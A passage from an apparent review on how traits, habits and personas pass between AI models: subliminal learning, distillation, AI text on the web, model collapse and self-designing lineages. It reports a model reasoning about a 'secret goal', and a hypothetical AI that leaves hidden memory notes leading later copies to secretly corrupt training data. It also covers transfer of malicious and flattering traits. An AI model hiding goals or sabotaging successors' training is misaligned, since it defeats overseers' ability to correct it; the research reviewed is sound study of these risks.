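Each teacher influenced students built on its own model much more than it influenced other students, though results varied a lot between runs. The contrast was even sharper for malicious answers, which a Qwen student of a malicious Qwen teacher gave 45% of the time. Students whose model differed from the teacher's all gave them less than 1% of the time. Choosing sequences that suited the student did not help. Some students shifted towards preferring owls early in training, but the shift did not last.

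Capabilities can pass in the same way. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a Qwen model trained to count letters in words reached 97.6% accuracy, then answered ordinary requests unrelated to counting. A copy without the counting training learned from these answers and improved at letter counting by 16.8 percentage points. A variant of the training raised the improvement to 32.5 points. A student from Nvidia's Nemotron family did not improve, getting 9.5% right.

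### Transfer between model families

Several other experiments in 2026 found transfer between unrelated models. Draganov and colleagues gave thousands of ordinary requests to a teacher model with a particular preference, such as a liking for the United Kingdom. They deleted every answer that mentioned the country, then used a language model that had been told the target to remove answers with even subtle signs of the preference. Students from other model families trained on the remaining answers still acquired the preference.

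Feng and colleagues describe follow-up work in which people and language models could often identify the preference by reading the filtered text, so the filter had not removed every sign of it. Answers to broad requests can express an attitude in many ways without naming its object. Any model can learn from such meaning, so this kind of transfer doesn't require shared weights. A list of numbers can convey very little meaning of this kind.

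A model can also pass on a trait by selecting training data, without writing any of it. Hu and colleagues used a small model called OLMo to score 740,000 existing pairs of answers, in which one answer was marked as better. They kept the 25,000 pairs in which instructing OLMo to be flattering most increased its preference for the better answer. Training on those pairs made OLMo and four unrelated models more flattering. The same procedure worked for harmful behaviour. Many models contribute to later ones by filtering data, as the dependency searches by Adhikesaven and colleagues showed, so a biased filter can spread its bias to models from any family.

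Tang and colleagues tested whether the teacher and student must start from the same point. They used families of small models that share some features and differ in others. In the number experiments, they counted how often a student preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than any control student did.

| What the teacher and student share | Runs above every control | Typical gain in those runs (percentage points) |
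|---|---|---|
| Everything (same Pythia model) | 97% | 35.3 |
| Starting weights, but not the order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Order of training data, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

The effect can therefore occur without a shared starting point, but it is then rare and small. Some of the largest gains between different Pythia models came after long training that damaged the student's general use of language, and a developer would probably notice that damage.

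When students had access to the teacher's full probabilities, however, a preference for bears passed in 26 of 30 pairings of different models. In 13 of the 30, a teacher from a different model had more influence than one made from the student's own model. But the teacher's probabilities include the probability of the word "bear" at every position, even when the text never mentions bears. When Tang and colleagues removed animal names from the comparison, the effect shrank sharply, and between two Pythia models of different sizes it almost disappeared. Most of the effect therefore came directly from the probabilities of animal names.

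### Why the experiments disagree

The training method accounts for many of the conflicting results. Blank and colleagues found no transfer when they adjusted all of the student's weights, and concluded that transfer requires a small adapter, which permits only simple changes. Feng and colleagues saw the same pattern with 25,800 number sequences. Fully retrained students named cats 3% of the time, compared with 87% for students with the smallest possible adapter. With 500,000 sequences, however, full retraining also passed on the preference for cats strongly.

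Feng and colleagues suggest that a general liking for cats is a simple change that explains a little of every sequence. A student with many adjustable weights and few examples can instead memorise the individual sequences. Using an adapter, which has fewer adjustable weights, or a larger dataset makes memorising harder, so the student is more likely to learn the general liking. Repeating 10,000 sequences forty times did not have the same effect as adding new ones. A developer who trains a student on millions of a teacher's answers is closer to the conditions where transfer occurs than the early failures suggested.

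A student may also fail to learn a trait that is present in the data. Hu and colleagues searched for the instruction that best explained a set of number sequences. For Qwen, 18 of the 20 instructions they recovered named the right animal. The search also worked on data from Llama models, whose students normally acquire almost no preference. Those students acquired the preference when Hu and colleagues added 16 meaningless fragments to their instructions, or retrained only the part that converts text into numbers. Ministral's apparent immunity might therefore disappear under a different training method, though nobody has tested this.

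Researchers also disagree about where in the numbers the signal lies. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) treats the teacher as something like a random scrambler of its inputs, which would explain why shuffling the numbers destroyed the effect in earlier experiments. But Tang and colleagues replaced a teacher's sequences with random numbers that occurred as often as they had in the originals, and this kept 40% to 92% of the effect in Pythia models and 5% to 36% in OLMo models. The signal may lie in different places in different models, so a filter that works for one could fail for another.

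### Attempts to prevent transfer

Filtering out mentions of a trait does not stop its transfer, which happened in these experiments even though nearly all of them used such a filter. Removing the signal itself is hard. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes an earlier finding that the signal depends on rare positions where teachers with different traits would choose different tokens. Leaving those positions out of training mostly removes the effect, but a developer needs a second teacher with a different trait to find them.

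Blocking one route by which a trait passes to a student model can also open another. *The Balloon Effect* (2026) fixed the numbers that carried a trait, but the students' behaviour still depended on which teacher they had learned from. In one case, students of a teacher that preferred ravens became more favourable to snails.

Yanagisawa and colleagues instead changed the training with a method called liminal training, which penalises the student for moving away from its original probabilities. The penalty is strong at first and falls to zero by the end. When students trained on worked mathematics solutions, the method cut the average rise in the probability of naming the teacher's animal from 3.3 percentage points to 0.9. Mathematics scores still improved by 22.2 points on average, compared with 23.0 under ordinary training, although the gap was 7.3 points for one Llama model. Rewording the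 prompts and freezing some of the student's layers were less reliable.

The same method did little in the digit experiment, where Kitkana and Arora found that it lowered accuracy only from 55% to 49%. The student learned digits more slowly under the penalty, then sped up again as the penalty faded. The method may work better in language models because they learn the trait mainly in a short period early in training.

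Liu and colleagues had more success by measuring the student's drift towards a chosen trait and penalising that drift only when it went too far. In Qwen, this cut the rate of malicious answers from 29.5% to 6.4% and how often the model chose owls from 30.7% to 1.7%, with almost no loss of accuracy on the number task. In Llama, accuracy fell by about four points in the animal tests. The method cannot protect against a trait that nobody suspects, because the developer has to name the trait in advance.

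These results seem to conflict with Feng and colleagues' finding that constraints on training make transfer stronger, partly because the constraints differ. An adapter limits how complicated the change to a student can be, and a liking for owls is simple enough to learn within that limit. Liminal training penalises any change in what the student would write, including the small changes in its numbers that teach it about owls. Feng and colleagues also report each method at the training speed that produced the most transfer, so their figures are closer to a worst case. These differences do not fully explain the conflict, because when Feng and colleagues trained students on chosen pairs of answers, a stronger penalty for moving away from the original model also increased transfer. A developer would have to test a countermeasure on its own combination of model, data and training method.

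### Distillation between competitors

A company can distil a rival's model by sending it many questions and training its own model on the answers. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of doing this to American models on an "industrial scale", as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict using their models' answers to build competing products. In talks in July, Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique.

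Sources disagree about how much the Chinese companies gain. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026), Reuters quotes an unnamed US official as saying that Washington regards distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. None of the three gave a measurement, and both sides have an interest in the answer. A fair test would train two students from the same starting model, one with the rival's answers and one without, and compare them.

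In this form of horizontal transmission, the rival usually receives text without the full probabilities, and it has normally pretrained its own model from different starting weights. The experiments suggest that skills, ways of reasoning and habits of style would still pass easily to the rival's model, because they are visible in the text. A subtle attitude might also pass if the questions are broad enough, but a hidden preference that shows up only in details peculiar to the teacher would mostly be lost.

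A company that distils a competitor's model chooses which behaviours to copy. A developer that retrains a model from its existing weights starts with all of its traits, wanted or not, but a competitor that asks the model only programming questions, and keeps only answers that pass its tests, will get mostly programming skill. The original developer can also limit what competitors copy by hiding the model's written-out reasoning. They can then train only on its conclusions, which also makes it harder to prove that they used the model's output.

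Horizontal transmission can make a trait more common while harming the lineage it came from. Suppose a Chinese model learns to program from Claude's answers and then attracts some of Anthropic's customers. Models in two lineages now program the way Claude does, but Anthropic has less revenue to train Claude's successors. The custom of having small families, which Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman studied in Italy, spread in much the same way.

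### What a retired teacher leaves behind

Hidden traits pass most easily between copies of the same model, so their inheritance depends more on shared weights than on a shared developer. If a developer uses a model's answers to train another version built from the same starting weights, the new version could inherit preferences that nobody knew about. If the developer instead pretrains the next model from random weights, most of this inheritance should stop, even if the developer reuses all the same answers. Traits that are visible in the text can still pass to the new model. If GPT-5.1 did inherit warmth from GPT-4o, it could have done so without sharing any of GPT-4o's weights.

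Retiring a model limits which distillation methods can still use it as a teacher. Some methods train the student on the teacher's probabilities for newly written text, so the teacher must still be running. Once a developer shuts down a model with private weights, only the developer can use these methods, by restarting the model from storage. Anyone who has the model's stored answers can still train a student on them. A large archive of answers also passes on a hidden trait better than a small one, if the student has the right starting weights.

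Distillation can also make a teacher's temporary trait permanent in the student. In most of these experiments, the teacher showed a preference for owls only while it was instructed to. The student had no such instruction, but acquired the preference in its weights. This is an unusual kind of Lamarckian inheritance, because the teacher's weights never contained the trait. A company that uses instructions to give a model a cheerful persona, and later trains a new model on its conversations, could unintentionally build the cheerfulness into the new model's weights.

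Testing the teacher is only a partial safeguard, because two teachers that behave alike in tests can pass on different amounts of the same trait. Tang and colleagues trained teachers on invented documents to give them a preference for bears. When the statements about bears came at the start of each document instead of the end, the teacher's preference was about as strong, but its students acquired much less of it.

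Nearly all this evidence concerns traits that researchers planted, most of them as simple as a favourite animal. *Open distillation of hereditary traits*, a post by the researcher Arthur Conmy, sets out a way to study traits that models already have. For example, Gemma 3 expresses negative emotion unusually often, so researchers train student models on its answers and measure whether they do the same. Researchers could also use this method to learn which traits models nearing retirement can pass on, but they would need to collect the models' answers, or keep the weights, before the models go out of service.

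## How older models' text reaches newer models, and what survives repeated copying

A model can influence later models even if nobody uses it as a teacher. Its answers end up on web pages, in company records and in AI agents' notes, and later models read them or train on them. This text can outlast the model by years. How much of the original behaviour persists depends on how accurately each new model copies it and how many models copy it.

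### AI text on the web

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that nearly a quarter of web pages contained some AI-generated text by August 2026, up from almost none before 2022. The study covers more than five million pages and corrects for detection tools' errors. Other estimates range from a tenth to a half, largely because they count different things. Pew Research Center found signs of AI authorship on about 10% of a random sample of 10,000 pages, and on more than a third of pages published since ChatGPT came out (The Next Web, 2026). But only 10% to 15% of pages include a publication date, so the second figure may not hold for new pages in general. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) puts the share at 35% of newly published sites. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) reports that AI has generated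 about half of new English-language articles since early 2025.

AI text is most common on pages at the edges of the web's link network and least common on the most central pages. Developers who prefer well-linked pages when choosing training data will therefore collect less of it. These estimates don't separate one model's writing from another's, so we can't use them to tell how much any retired model contributed.

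Some models from companies other than OpenAI have introduced themselves as ChatGPT. They could have picked up the name through distillation or from web pages that contain conversations with ChatGPT. The wrong name is good evidence that text from ChatGPT reached the model, but weak evidence of how it got there or whether the model also picked up any of ChatGPT's other habits.

Text about AI systems can also affect a new model, whoever wrote it. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes a test in which Claude Opus 4's reasoning began with "I should be careful not to reveal my secret goal of". The model continued with "making paperclips", a goal familiar from stories about AI takeover. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that Claude's later training encouraged this goal, so they infer that it came from pretraining, though they did not trace it to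 particular documents.

Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many versions of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model used German, although its training data contained no examples of Pangolin doing so. A later model might therefore be able to imitate a retired model after training only on news stories that describe its manner, at least when someone asks it to.

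### Records that companies and agents keep

The best-documented case of a habit passing between models through stored text is the overuse of the word "goblin" by OpenAI's models. After the company launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers and "gremlin" 52% more common. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a setting that gave ChatGPT a "Nerdy" personality. This setting produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". OpenAI found that in 76.2% of datasets, the reward it had used to train the personality was higher for answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins than for other answers to the same problem.

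During training, the model mentioned goblins more often even when it wasn't told to be nerdy. OpenAI also found many goblins in the example answers it used to train GPT-5.5. The company describes a loop in which a reward makes a habit more common, the model's answers go into the training data, and the next round of training strengthens the habit. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy setting, yet it mentioned these creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did.

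The training data did contain goblins, but how much they contributed to the model's habit of mentioning them is an inference. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the faulty reward may also have acted on it directly. To separate the two effects, OpenAI would have to train one version without the old answers and another without the reward. OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy setting in March 2026, but that alone did not stop the habit. It later removed both the reward and the training examples with creature words.

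Text can also pass between models without any training. An AI agent on a long project often keeps notes for itself or for other agents. If a company replaces the model behind the agent and keeps the notes, the new model starts by reading what the old one wrote. Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* imagines an AI that dislikes how its developer treats AI systems and occasionally writes a note about it in a memory people cannot read. Later copies read the note, the concern grows, and eventually they act on it by secretly corrupting the training data of future models. Nobody has reported a case like this.

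### Personas that spread through users

In 2025 some ChatGPT users began to post long mystical texts on Reddit on behalf of AI personas they believed they had awakened. Adele Lopez looked through hundreds, perhaps thousands, of these accounts and described them in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*. The personas shared many interests, especially spirals, recursion and their own consciousness. Lopez found almost no cases that fitted the pattern before January 2025 and a sudden increase in April. Most cases began with ChatGPT, probably GPT-4o.

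The users spread several kinds of text. "Seeds" are short prompts meant to bring out a similar persona in someone else's chatbot. Lopez tried a few, and about half worked, even on GPT-5. "Spores" are longer files that define one persona so that a user can restore it later or move it to another company's model. A persona saved this way can outlast GPT-4o even if no later model trains on the file, because the user only has to paste it into a new conversation. Many users also published manifestos, often saying that they wanted the ideas to enter the training data of future models.

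Lopez observed the posts, their timing and the effect of some seeds. The idea that personas pursue their own interests, and that many are parasites on their users, is an interpretation. Lopez also found the accounts by searching for the pattern, so they can't be used to estimate how common it is. Nobody has shown that a later model learned a persona from the manifestos, which is the most important gap in the evidence. Lopez suspects that the "spiritual bliss" that Claude models drifted into when talking to each other is the same phenomenon. But Claude could have learned similar themes from the same human writing about mysticism, without a persona passing from one model to the other.

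*Persona Parasitology* applies the biology of parasites to these cases. It treats the pattern of text as the replicator and the persona as more like a symptom of infection, so a persona can be sincerely kind while the text that produces it spreads in a harmful way. A pattern that depends on a long private relationship does badly if it ruins the user's life, but one that spreads through training data depends on the user only until a manifesto is online, so it can do more harm and still spread.

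The essay predicts that distinct strains will develop for different routes, and it accepts that if the phenomenon still looked uniform in late 2026, that would count against the theory. A fair test would need a new survey of personas chosen without regard to the expected differences. The strains might not stay distinct, because users can combine pieces of any texts they like, which parasites cannot easily do with their genes.

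### Whether to filter out older models' text

*Persona Parasitology* recommends removing such texts from training data, and some people would go further and remove all writing by older models. That writing may be full of repetition, mistakes and invented facts, and training on it takes computing power that could be used to train on better text. The goblins show what can happen when a developer reuses answers without checking them for odd habits.

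The writer Gwern Branwen disagrees in *AI Cannibalism Can Be Good*, arguing in part that older models had access to information that newer ones lack. OpenAI has deleted the original training data of GPT-3, its 2020 model, so GPT-3's answers may reflect books that later models never saw. People who rate answers today can't rate them as they would have in 2020. If someone used an old model to write a blog post from a private collection of documents, the post may be the only public trace of that collection.

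People also add information when they choose among a model's answers. Picking the best of 1,024 answers adds up to 10 bits, because $\log_2 1024 = 10$, and a comment that points out a mistake adds more. An answer can also save later models work. For example, if an old model used a chess program to find a strong move, a new model can learn from the recorded move without repeating the search. Gwern sees some value even in the faults, since a model that knows how GPT-3 typically went wrong will be less likely to believe what GPT-3 wrote.

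These arguments explain how old text could be valuable, but Gwern does not measure how often it is. Most of the benefits come from answers that somebody has selected, checked or supplied with new facts, so they would not justify keeping millions of unread answers. Filtering by quality would make more sense than filtering by authorship, but it is hard to do with text from the web. According to *SynthSentry* (2026), existing ways of making AI text safe to train on assume that the developer controls the whole process, knows which model wrote the text, or has labels for it.

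### Copying fidelity and the number of learners

Whether a custom or story outlives the people who first knew it depends partly on how accurately others copy it. Suppose each new model learns only from the one before it and keeps a certain trait with probability 0.8. The chance that the trait lasts ten generations is $0.8^{10}$, or about 11%.

The number of learners can make up for poor copying. If each model with the trait teaches two successors, and each successor keeps it with probability 0.8, the expected number of carriers grows by a factor of 1.6 per generation. After ten generations there will be about 110 on average. The trait can still disappear early by bad luck. If $q$ is the chance that it eventually dies out, then each successor either loses it or keeps it and has a line that dies out later, so

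$$q=(0.2+0.8q)^2$$

The solution below 1 is $q=0.0625$, so the trait has a 94% chance of lasting indefinitely, even though each copying attempt is no more reliable than before. With two learners per carrier, a trait can last indefinitely if copying succeeds more than half the time.

A trait can gain carriers without becoming more common. If every model has two successors, there will be 1,024 models after ten generations, and 110 carriers will again be about 11% of them. The trait keeps its share only if its carriers have 1.25 times as many successors as the average model. A preference for copying some sources over others can give carriers this advantage. People tend to copy those who are successful or admired, and developers similarly prefer to train on the answers of strong models and on answers that users liked. A popular model's habit can therefore spread even if the habit did nothing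 to make the model popular.

A web page can go unread for years, so a later generation of models may still pick up a trait from the original page that an earlier generation missed. A song passed on only by teaching is lost if one generation fails to learn it.

### Attractors

A form can also stay common without being copied very accurately, if copiers tend to re-create it. Suppose, as before, that 20% of the successors of models with a trait lose it, and that 5% of the successors of models without it develop it on their own. The trait's share then settles at $0.05/(0.05+0.20)$, or 20%, whatever it was originally. The anthropologist Dan Sperber and others call a form that repeated copying drifts towards a "cultural attractor". For example, people who retell a story may all change it in the same direction because the new version is easier to remember.

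Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, looked for attractors by passing 20 human-written texts through chains of language models. The first copy of a model received a text and an instruction to rephrase it, take inspiration from it or continue it. The next copy received the result with the same instruction, and so on for 50 steps. The researchers ran every combination of six models, three instructions and 20 texts five times, and measured how toxic, positive, difficult and long the texts became.

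For each property they fitted a straight line that predicts the final value $x_{50}$ from the initial value $x_0$:

$$x_{50}=I+s\,x_0$$

If $s$ lies between −1 and 1, repeating the chain brings every text closer to the attractor, $I/(1-s)$. The attractor's strength is $1-s$. With $I=0.07$ and $s=0.3$, for example, the attractor is at 0.1. A text that starts with a toxicity of 0.9 ends the first chain at 0.34 and would end a second one at 0.17.

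Toxicity had the strongest attractors and quickly fell to nearly zero. The pull towards an attractor was also stronger when the task gave models more freedom. It was strongest when they continued a text, weaker when they took inspiration from it, and weakest when they rephrased it. GPT-3.5 and the smaller Llama 3 model made texts shorter on average, while Mixtral and GPT-4o mini made them longer. The first step often did not predict the final result. When the task was to take inspiration from a text, Mistral's model at first wrote less toxic text than the smaller Llama 3 model, but after nine steps Llama's text was much less toxic than Mistral's.

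The method assumes a single attractor, but the data did not always fit that assumption. With the Llama 3 models, positivity split into two groups, which a straight line cannot represent. Instructions may also account for part of what looks like a model's own bias. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) therefore repeated a similar experiment under three sets of instructions, one of which removed every demand about accuracy and just told the model to relay the message.

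Some details survive many retellings even as the rest of a text changes. In *Cultural evolution in populations of Large Language Models* (2024), 50 agents retold a story in turn. The word "magic" lasted almost to the end, while "learn" disappeared within a few generations. The story changed in bursts separated by stable periods, as stories retold by people often do in similar experiments.

### Traits followed through successive models

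The telephone game doesn't test whether a trait would survive if each model trained on the previous model's writing, because the models in the game never change. In *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, Xie and Hu (2026) write that it is worth investigating whether traits persist over several rounds of distillation, and two groups have now tested this.

In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave each model one of seven traits, including flattery, superstitious optimism, contempt for humanity and "bliss", a mystical tone much like that of the spiral personas. Each model answered requests for advice, and the researchers trained a fresh copy of the original model on those answers, so only the text passed from one generation to the next. Another AI model scored the strength of the trait from 1 to 100.

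Most traits stayed about the same or faded. With enough training examples, bliss lasted at least 20 generations. Traits seldom became stronger, and the increases often disappeared when the setup changed slightly. Superstitious optimism grew when the first model had trained on 24 examples, but with 26 it almost vanished by the sixth generation. When Roe and colleagues repeated the successful runs with different random choices, optimism never grew again in ten attempts, and flattery grew in five of ten. In a version where models wrote free-form documents, as they might for the web, a trait grew by 15 points or more in only 12 of 270 runs. The stronger trait usually came with worse writing, and one optimistic model eventually produced little except lucky emojis.

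The exception was preference training, in which a model learns to favour one answer over another. Roe and colleagues treated the latest model's answers as better than the original model's, and continued training from the latest weights. Traits then grew reliably, sometimes to an extreme, while the answers stayed fairly coherent. The growth mostly disappeared when each generation started again from the original weights. This procedure pushes a trait further in the same direction every time, whereas copying alone reproduces it imperfectly. A company that keeps updating one model on feedback from users who like flattery could similarly make the model more and more flattering.

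These experiments used small datasets and only 12 test questions per trait, and other work has found more growth. Roe and colleagues cite a study in which a political bias became stronger as GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, was repeatedly trained on its own political articles.

*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) extended the number-sequence experiment to ten generations in three separate lineages. In each lineage, a small Qwen model trained to prefer owls first continued 30,000 number sequences. A fresh copy of the original model trained on the answers that contained no words, then wrote the sequences for the next generation.

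When asked to choose an animal, the first model mentioned owls in every answer. The rate was 55.6% in the first generation trained on numbers and 21.1% in the tenth. The original model never mentioned owls in 300 answers. After the first step, each generation kept on average about 90% of the previous generation's rate, and the losses became smaller. If each had kept only 80%, as in the earlier example, the rate would have fallen to about 7%. Ten generations are too few to tell whether the rate would reach zero.

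Vo and colleagues also measured how far each model's internal activity had shifted in the direction of the owl-loving models. By the tenth generation, this shift was still 57.5% of its original size. When they removed the standard instruction that Qwen models receive at the start of a conversation, the tenth-generation models never mentioned owls, but the shift remained. Adding a tenth-generation model's shift to the original model made it mention owls in 19% of its answers, even without the instruction. A trait can disappear from a model's behaviour in one setting while the internal shift that can produce it remains.

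These lineages may have been unusually favourable to the trait's survival. The researchers chose two of the three because their first models produced many usable sequences. Among eight first models that all mentioned owls every time, the share of answers that passed the filter ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%. In another lineage, the first model answered mostly in words, so too little data passed and the trait died out. Every generation also started from the same weights, the condition in which subliminal learning works best.

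### Model collapse

Models can also lose knowledge, quality and variety when each generation trains on the output of the last, which is called model collapse. Rare content disappears first. Suppose that one document in a thousand mentions a certain fact, and that a model learns to mention it at exactly that rate. If the model then writes 1,000 documents for its successor, there is a 37% chance ($0.999^{1000}$) that none of them mentions the fact. In that case, neither the successor nor any later model in the chain can learn the fact from that data.

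Xie and Hu report that, in a simple model of the process, if no human text enters, the language model eventually produces the same output every time. The chance that a given output is the last one left equals its original probability. The same result holds in population genetics for gene variants that have no effect on fitness, whose frequencies change by chance until one takes over. Collapse can therefore happen without selection. The settings developers use to make answers more predictable can speed it up, because they remove unlikely outputs in every generation.

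Human data can prevent this by restoring rare content. If 100 of the 1,000 documents in each round are new human ones, the lost fact has about a 10% chance of returning each round. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that, for data that follow a bell curve, collapse is unavoidable when model output entirely replaces real data. It also finds that even 1% real data changes the outcome fundamentally. But no single percentage is safe for every kind of model. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) found that errors kept building up with 10% fresh data per round in experiments on diffusion models, which are common in image generation.

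Keeping the old data and adding model output to it is much safer than replacing it, although *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) notes that even then the guarantee against collapse depends on technical conditions. The quality of the first model and the growth of the dataset also matter. Checking the model output can help too. The method in *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) has a model generate many new questions, chooses those that target its weaknesses, and trains a fresh copy of the original model on verified answers to all the questions so far.

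Some of the disagreement about how serious model collapse is comes from different definitions. Xie and Hu write that even a small proportion of AI text can cause collapse. That is easier to believe under the definition in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026), which requires only that a model do significantly worse than one trained on the same amount of natural data. Others use "collapse" only for models that get worse every round until they are useless. Gwern considers the collapse results irrelevant to real training, because no developer throws away all its human data. This is a good answer to predictions that models will become useless, but a model trained on a mixture with too little human text could still lose rare knowledge.

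Keeping old training data also makes an old model's habits last longer. Suppose a habit never occurs in human writing, humans write one fifth of the new text each round, and each model shows the habit as often as its training data does. If developers train only on the newest text, the habit falls to 11% of its original frequency after ten rounds. If they keep all the old text and add the same amount of new text each round, it falls only to 66%. Unless developers filter out retired models' writing, keeping old data preserves it along with rare human knowledge.

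## Which lineages last when AI systems design their successors

People have made most of the decisions about what each new model will be like, but AI systems are now taking on part of that work. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from about 1% earlier in the year, according to *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* (Reuters, 2026). Claude did none of the measured work fully autonomously.

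A lineage of AI models that design their successors can fail even if its members do their jobs well, because they may be poor designers. Harris studies this with a mathematical model in which programs design their descendants and people decide how much computing power to give each program's descendants.

### Programs on a branching tree

With random, reversible mutation, a population in constant conditions settles into a stable mixture of types. Harris does not expect self-designing programs to reach such a balance, because their changes are large and directed. They are also very unlikely to return to an earlier design by accident, since one terabyte of memory could hold any one of about $7\times10^{2408239965311}$ different programs. Nearly all of these would crash or run forever without doing anything.

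Harris therefore places programs on an infinite tree. Each branch leads from a program to one that it might design, and no path leads back. If $y_n(t)$ is the amount of program $n$ running in generation $t$, the amount of program $m$ in the next generation is

$$y_m(t+1)=\sum_n Q_{mn}\,f_n\,y_n(t)$$

Here $Q_{mn}$ is the probability that program $n$ designs program $m$, and $f_n$ is the fitness of program $n$, meaning the computing resources that people give to its descendants. If a program has fitness 2 and designs X 70% of the time and Y 30% of the time, one unit of it produces 1.4 units of X and 0.6 units of Y.

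People control a program's fitness but not its design probabilities, which depend only on the program and the computer it runs on. People might base fitness on how well the program does other tasks, or on their own judgement of it and its descendants. A program that doesn't produce a successor in the time allowed has a fitness of zero.

This division of control is partly realistic. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes people as still setting research priorities and deciding whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. But people also do much of the design work, so for now the design probabilities depend on them too.

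### The lineage exponent

Suppose program A has a fitness of 1.5, but all its descendants have 1.0. Program B has a fitness of 1.0, and all its descendants have 1.1. Both start with one unit.

| Generation | Size of A's lineage | Size of B's lineage | B's share | Mean fitness of everything running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 50% | 1.25 |
| 1 | 1.50 | 1.00 | 40% | 1.04 |
| 5 | 1.50 | 1.46 | 49% | 1.05 |
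| 6 | 1.50 | 1.61 | 52% | 1.05 |
| 20 | 1.50 | 6.12 | 80% | 1.08 |
| 50 | 1.50 | 106.72 | 99% | 1.10 |

A's lineage gets a head start and then stops growing, and B's overtakes it in the sixth generation. Harris measures this long-run growth with the lineage exponent. If $Z_n(s)$ is the total size of program $n$'s lineage after $s$ generations, starting from one unit, the exponent is

$$g_n=\lim_{s\to\infty} Z_n(s)^{1/s}$$

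A's lineage exponent is 1.0 and B's is 1.1. A's own fitness of 1.5 has no effect on its exponent, because one generation does not change an average over infinitely many.

In each generation, the size of a lineage is multiplied by the mean fitness of its members. Its long-run growth therefore depends on the geometric mean of these values, which bad generations lower more than they lower an ordinary average. If a lineage's mean fitness alternates between 2 and 0.4, the ordinary average is 1.2. But the lineage shrinks by a fifth every two generations, so one with a steady mean fitness of 1 would outlast it.

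The exponent can't rise along a line of descent. Suppose program $m$ appears $k$ generations after its ancestor $n$, which produces an amount $c$ of it. All of $m$'s descendants are also descendants of $n$, so

$$Z_n(t+k)\ge c\,Z_m(t)$$

The constant $c$ has no effect in the long run because its $n$th root approaches 1 as $n$ grows. If $c$ is 0.01, its hundredth root is 0.955 and its thousandth root is 0.995. The ancestor's exponent must therefore be at least as high as the descendant's. Fitness can still rise, as it does from B to its descendants, because B's exponent of 1.1 already includes that improvement.

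Another of Harris's examples shows how this narrows down which lines survive. The first program has a fitness of 1 and is equally likely to design a successor with a fitness of 1.5 or 0.5. Each later program is also equally likely to design a fitter or a less fit successor, but the change in fitness halves every generation. The 1.5 program can therefore design a successor with a fitness of 1.75 or 1.25.

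Each program's exponent is the highest fitness that its descendants can approach. This is 2 for the first program and the 1.5 program, but only 1 for the 0.5 program, whose descendants fall from half the population to a quarter in the next generation and a tenth in the one after. The 1.25 program is fitter than the first program, but its descendants can never exceed 1.5, so its line does not last either. Only the line that takes the better option every time lasts.

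Two lineages can have the same exponent and still fare differently. If one always has a fitness of 1 and the other has a fitness of 1/2, then 2/3, then 3/4 and so on, both have an exponent of 1. But after 99 generations the second lineage is a hundredth of its original size, and its share of the population approaches zero. Some lineages have no exponent because their average growth rate never converges, for instance if they alternate between ever longer periods at fitness 1 and fitness 2. Such a lineage may repeatedly come close to taking over, with its rivals recovering each time.

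Biology has a milder version of the same effect, called survival of the flattest. In a virus with a high mutation rate, a type whose mutants nearly all work can displace a fitter type whose mutants mostly fail. Harris gives a formula for this. Suppose there are two traits, and one fitness peak is twice as high as another but only as wide as a typical mutation, while the lower peak is ten times wider. The population on the higher peak then multiplies by about 0.76 each generation and the one on the lower peak by about 0.90, so the second population takes over.

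### Estimating a lineage's prospects

Nobody can measure a lineage exponent directly, because it depends on generations that don't exist yet. Engineers who build self-improving programming agents use a rough substitute. Each agent consists of a language model and code that gives the model tools and instructions, and the agent improves by rewriting this code. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), the developers of one such system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, found that an agent's test score was a poor guide to its potential for self-improvement. Their system chooses which agent to develop further by combining each agent's results with those of all its descendants.

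Suppose one agent solves 8 of its 10 test tasks and its descendants solve 30 of 90, while another agent solves 5 of 10 and its descendants solve 65 of 90. The first agent has the better score, but its family has solved 38% of its tasks overall, compared with 70% for the second agent's family. The system would usually develop the second agent, but its choice is partly random, so a family with few test results still has a chance.

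This measure has the same purpose as the lineage exponent, but it averages test scores instead of measuring growth. It also relies on past results, and a family that has improved quickly so far may have no room left to improve.

### Why fitness need not rise

In the example of A and B, selection works as expected, but the population's mean fitness falls from 1.25 to 1.04 in one generation and never exceeds 1.1 again. This happens because A's successors don't inherit its high fitness. In the Price equation, the transmission term is negative and outweighs the selection term.

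Fitness can even fall towards zero. Suppose each program designs exactly one kind of successor, and each successor is half as fit as its parent. If there is no competing line, these programs make up the whole population, however unfit they become. A capable AI might design worse successors because, as Harris points out, a temporary drop in fitness could be a necessary step towards later success. Designing a good successor may also be a different skill from the ones that people reward, as the Huxley-Gödel results suggest.

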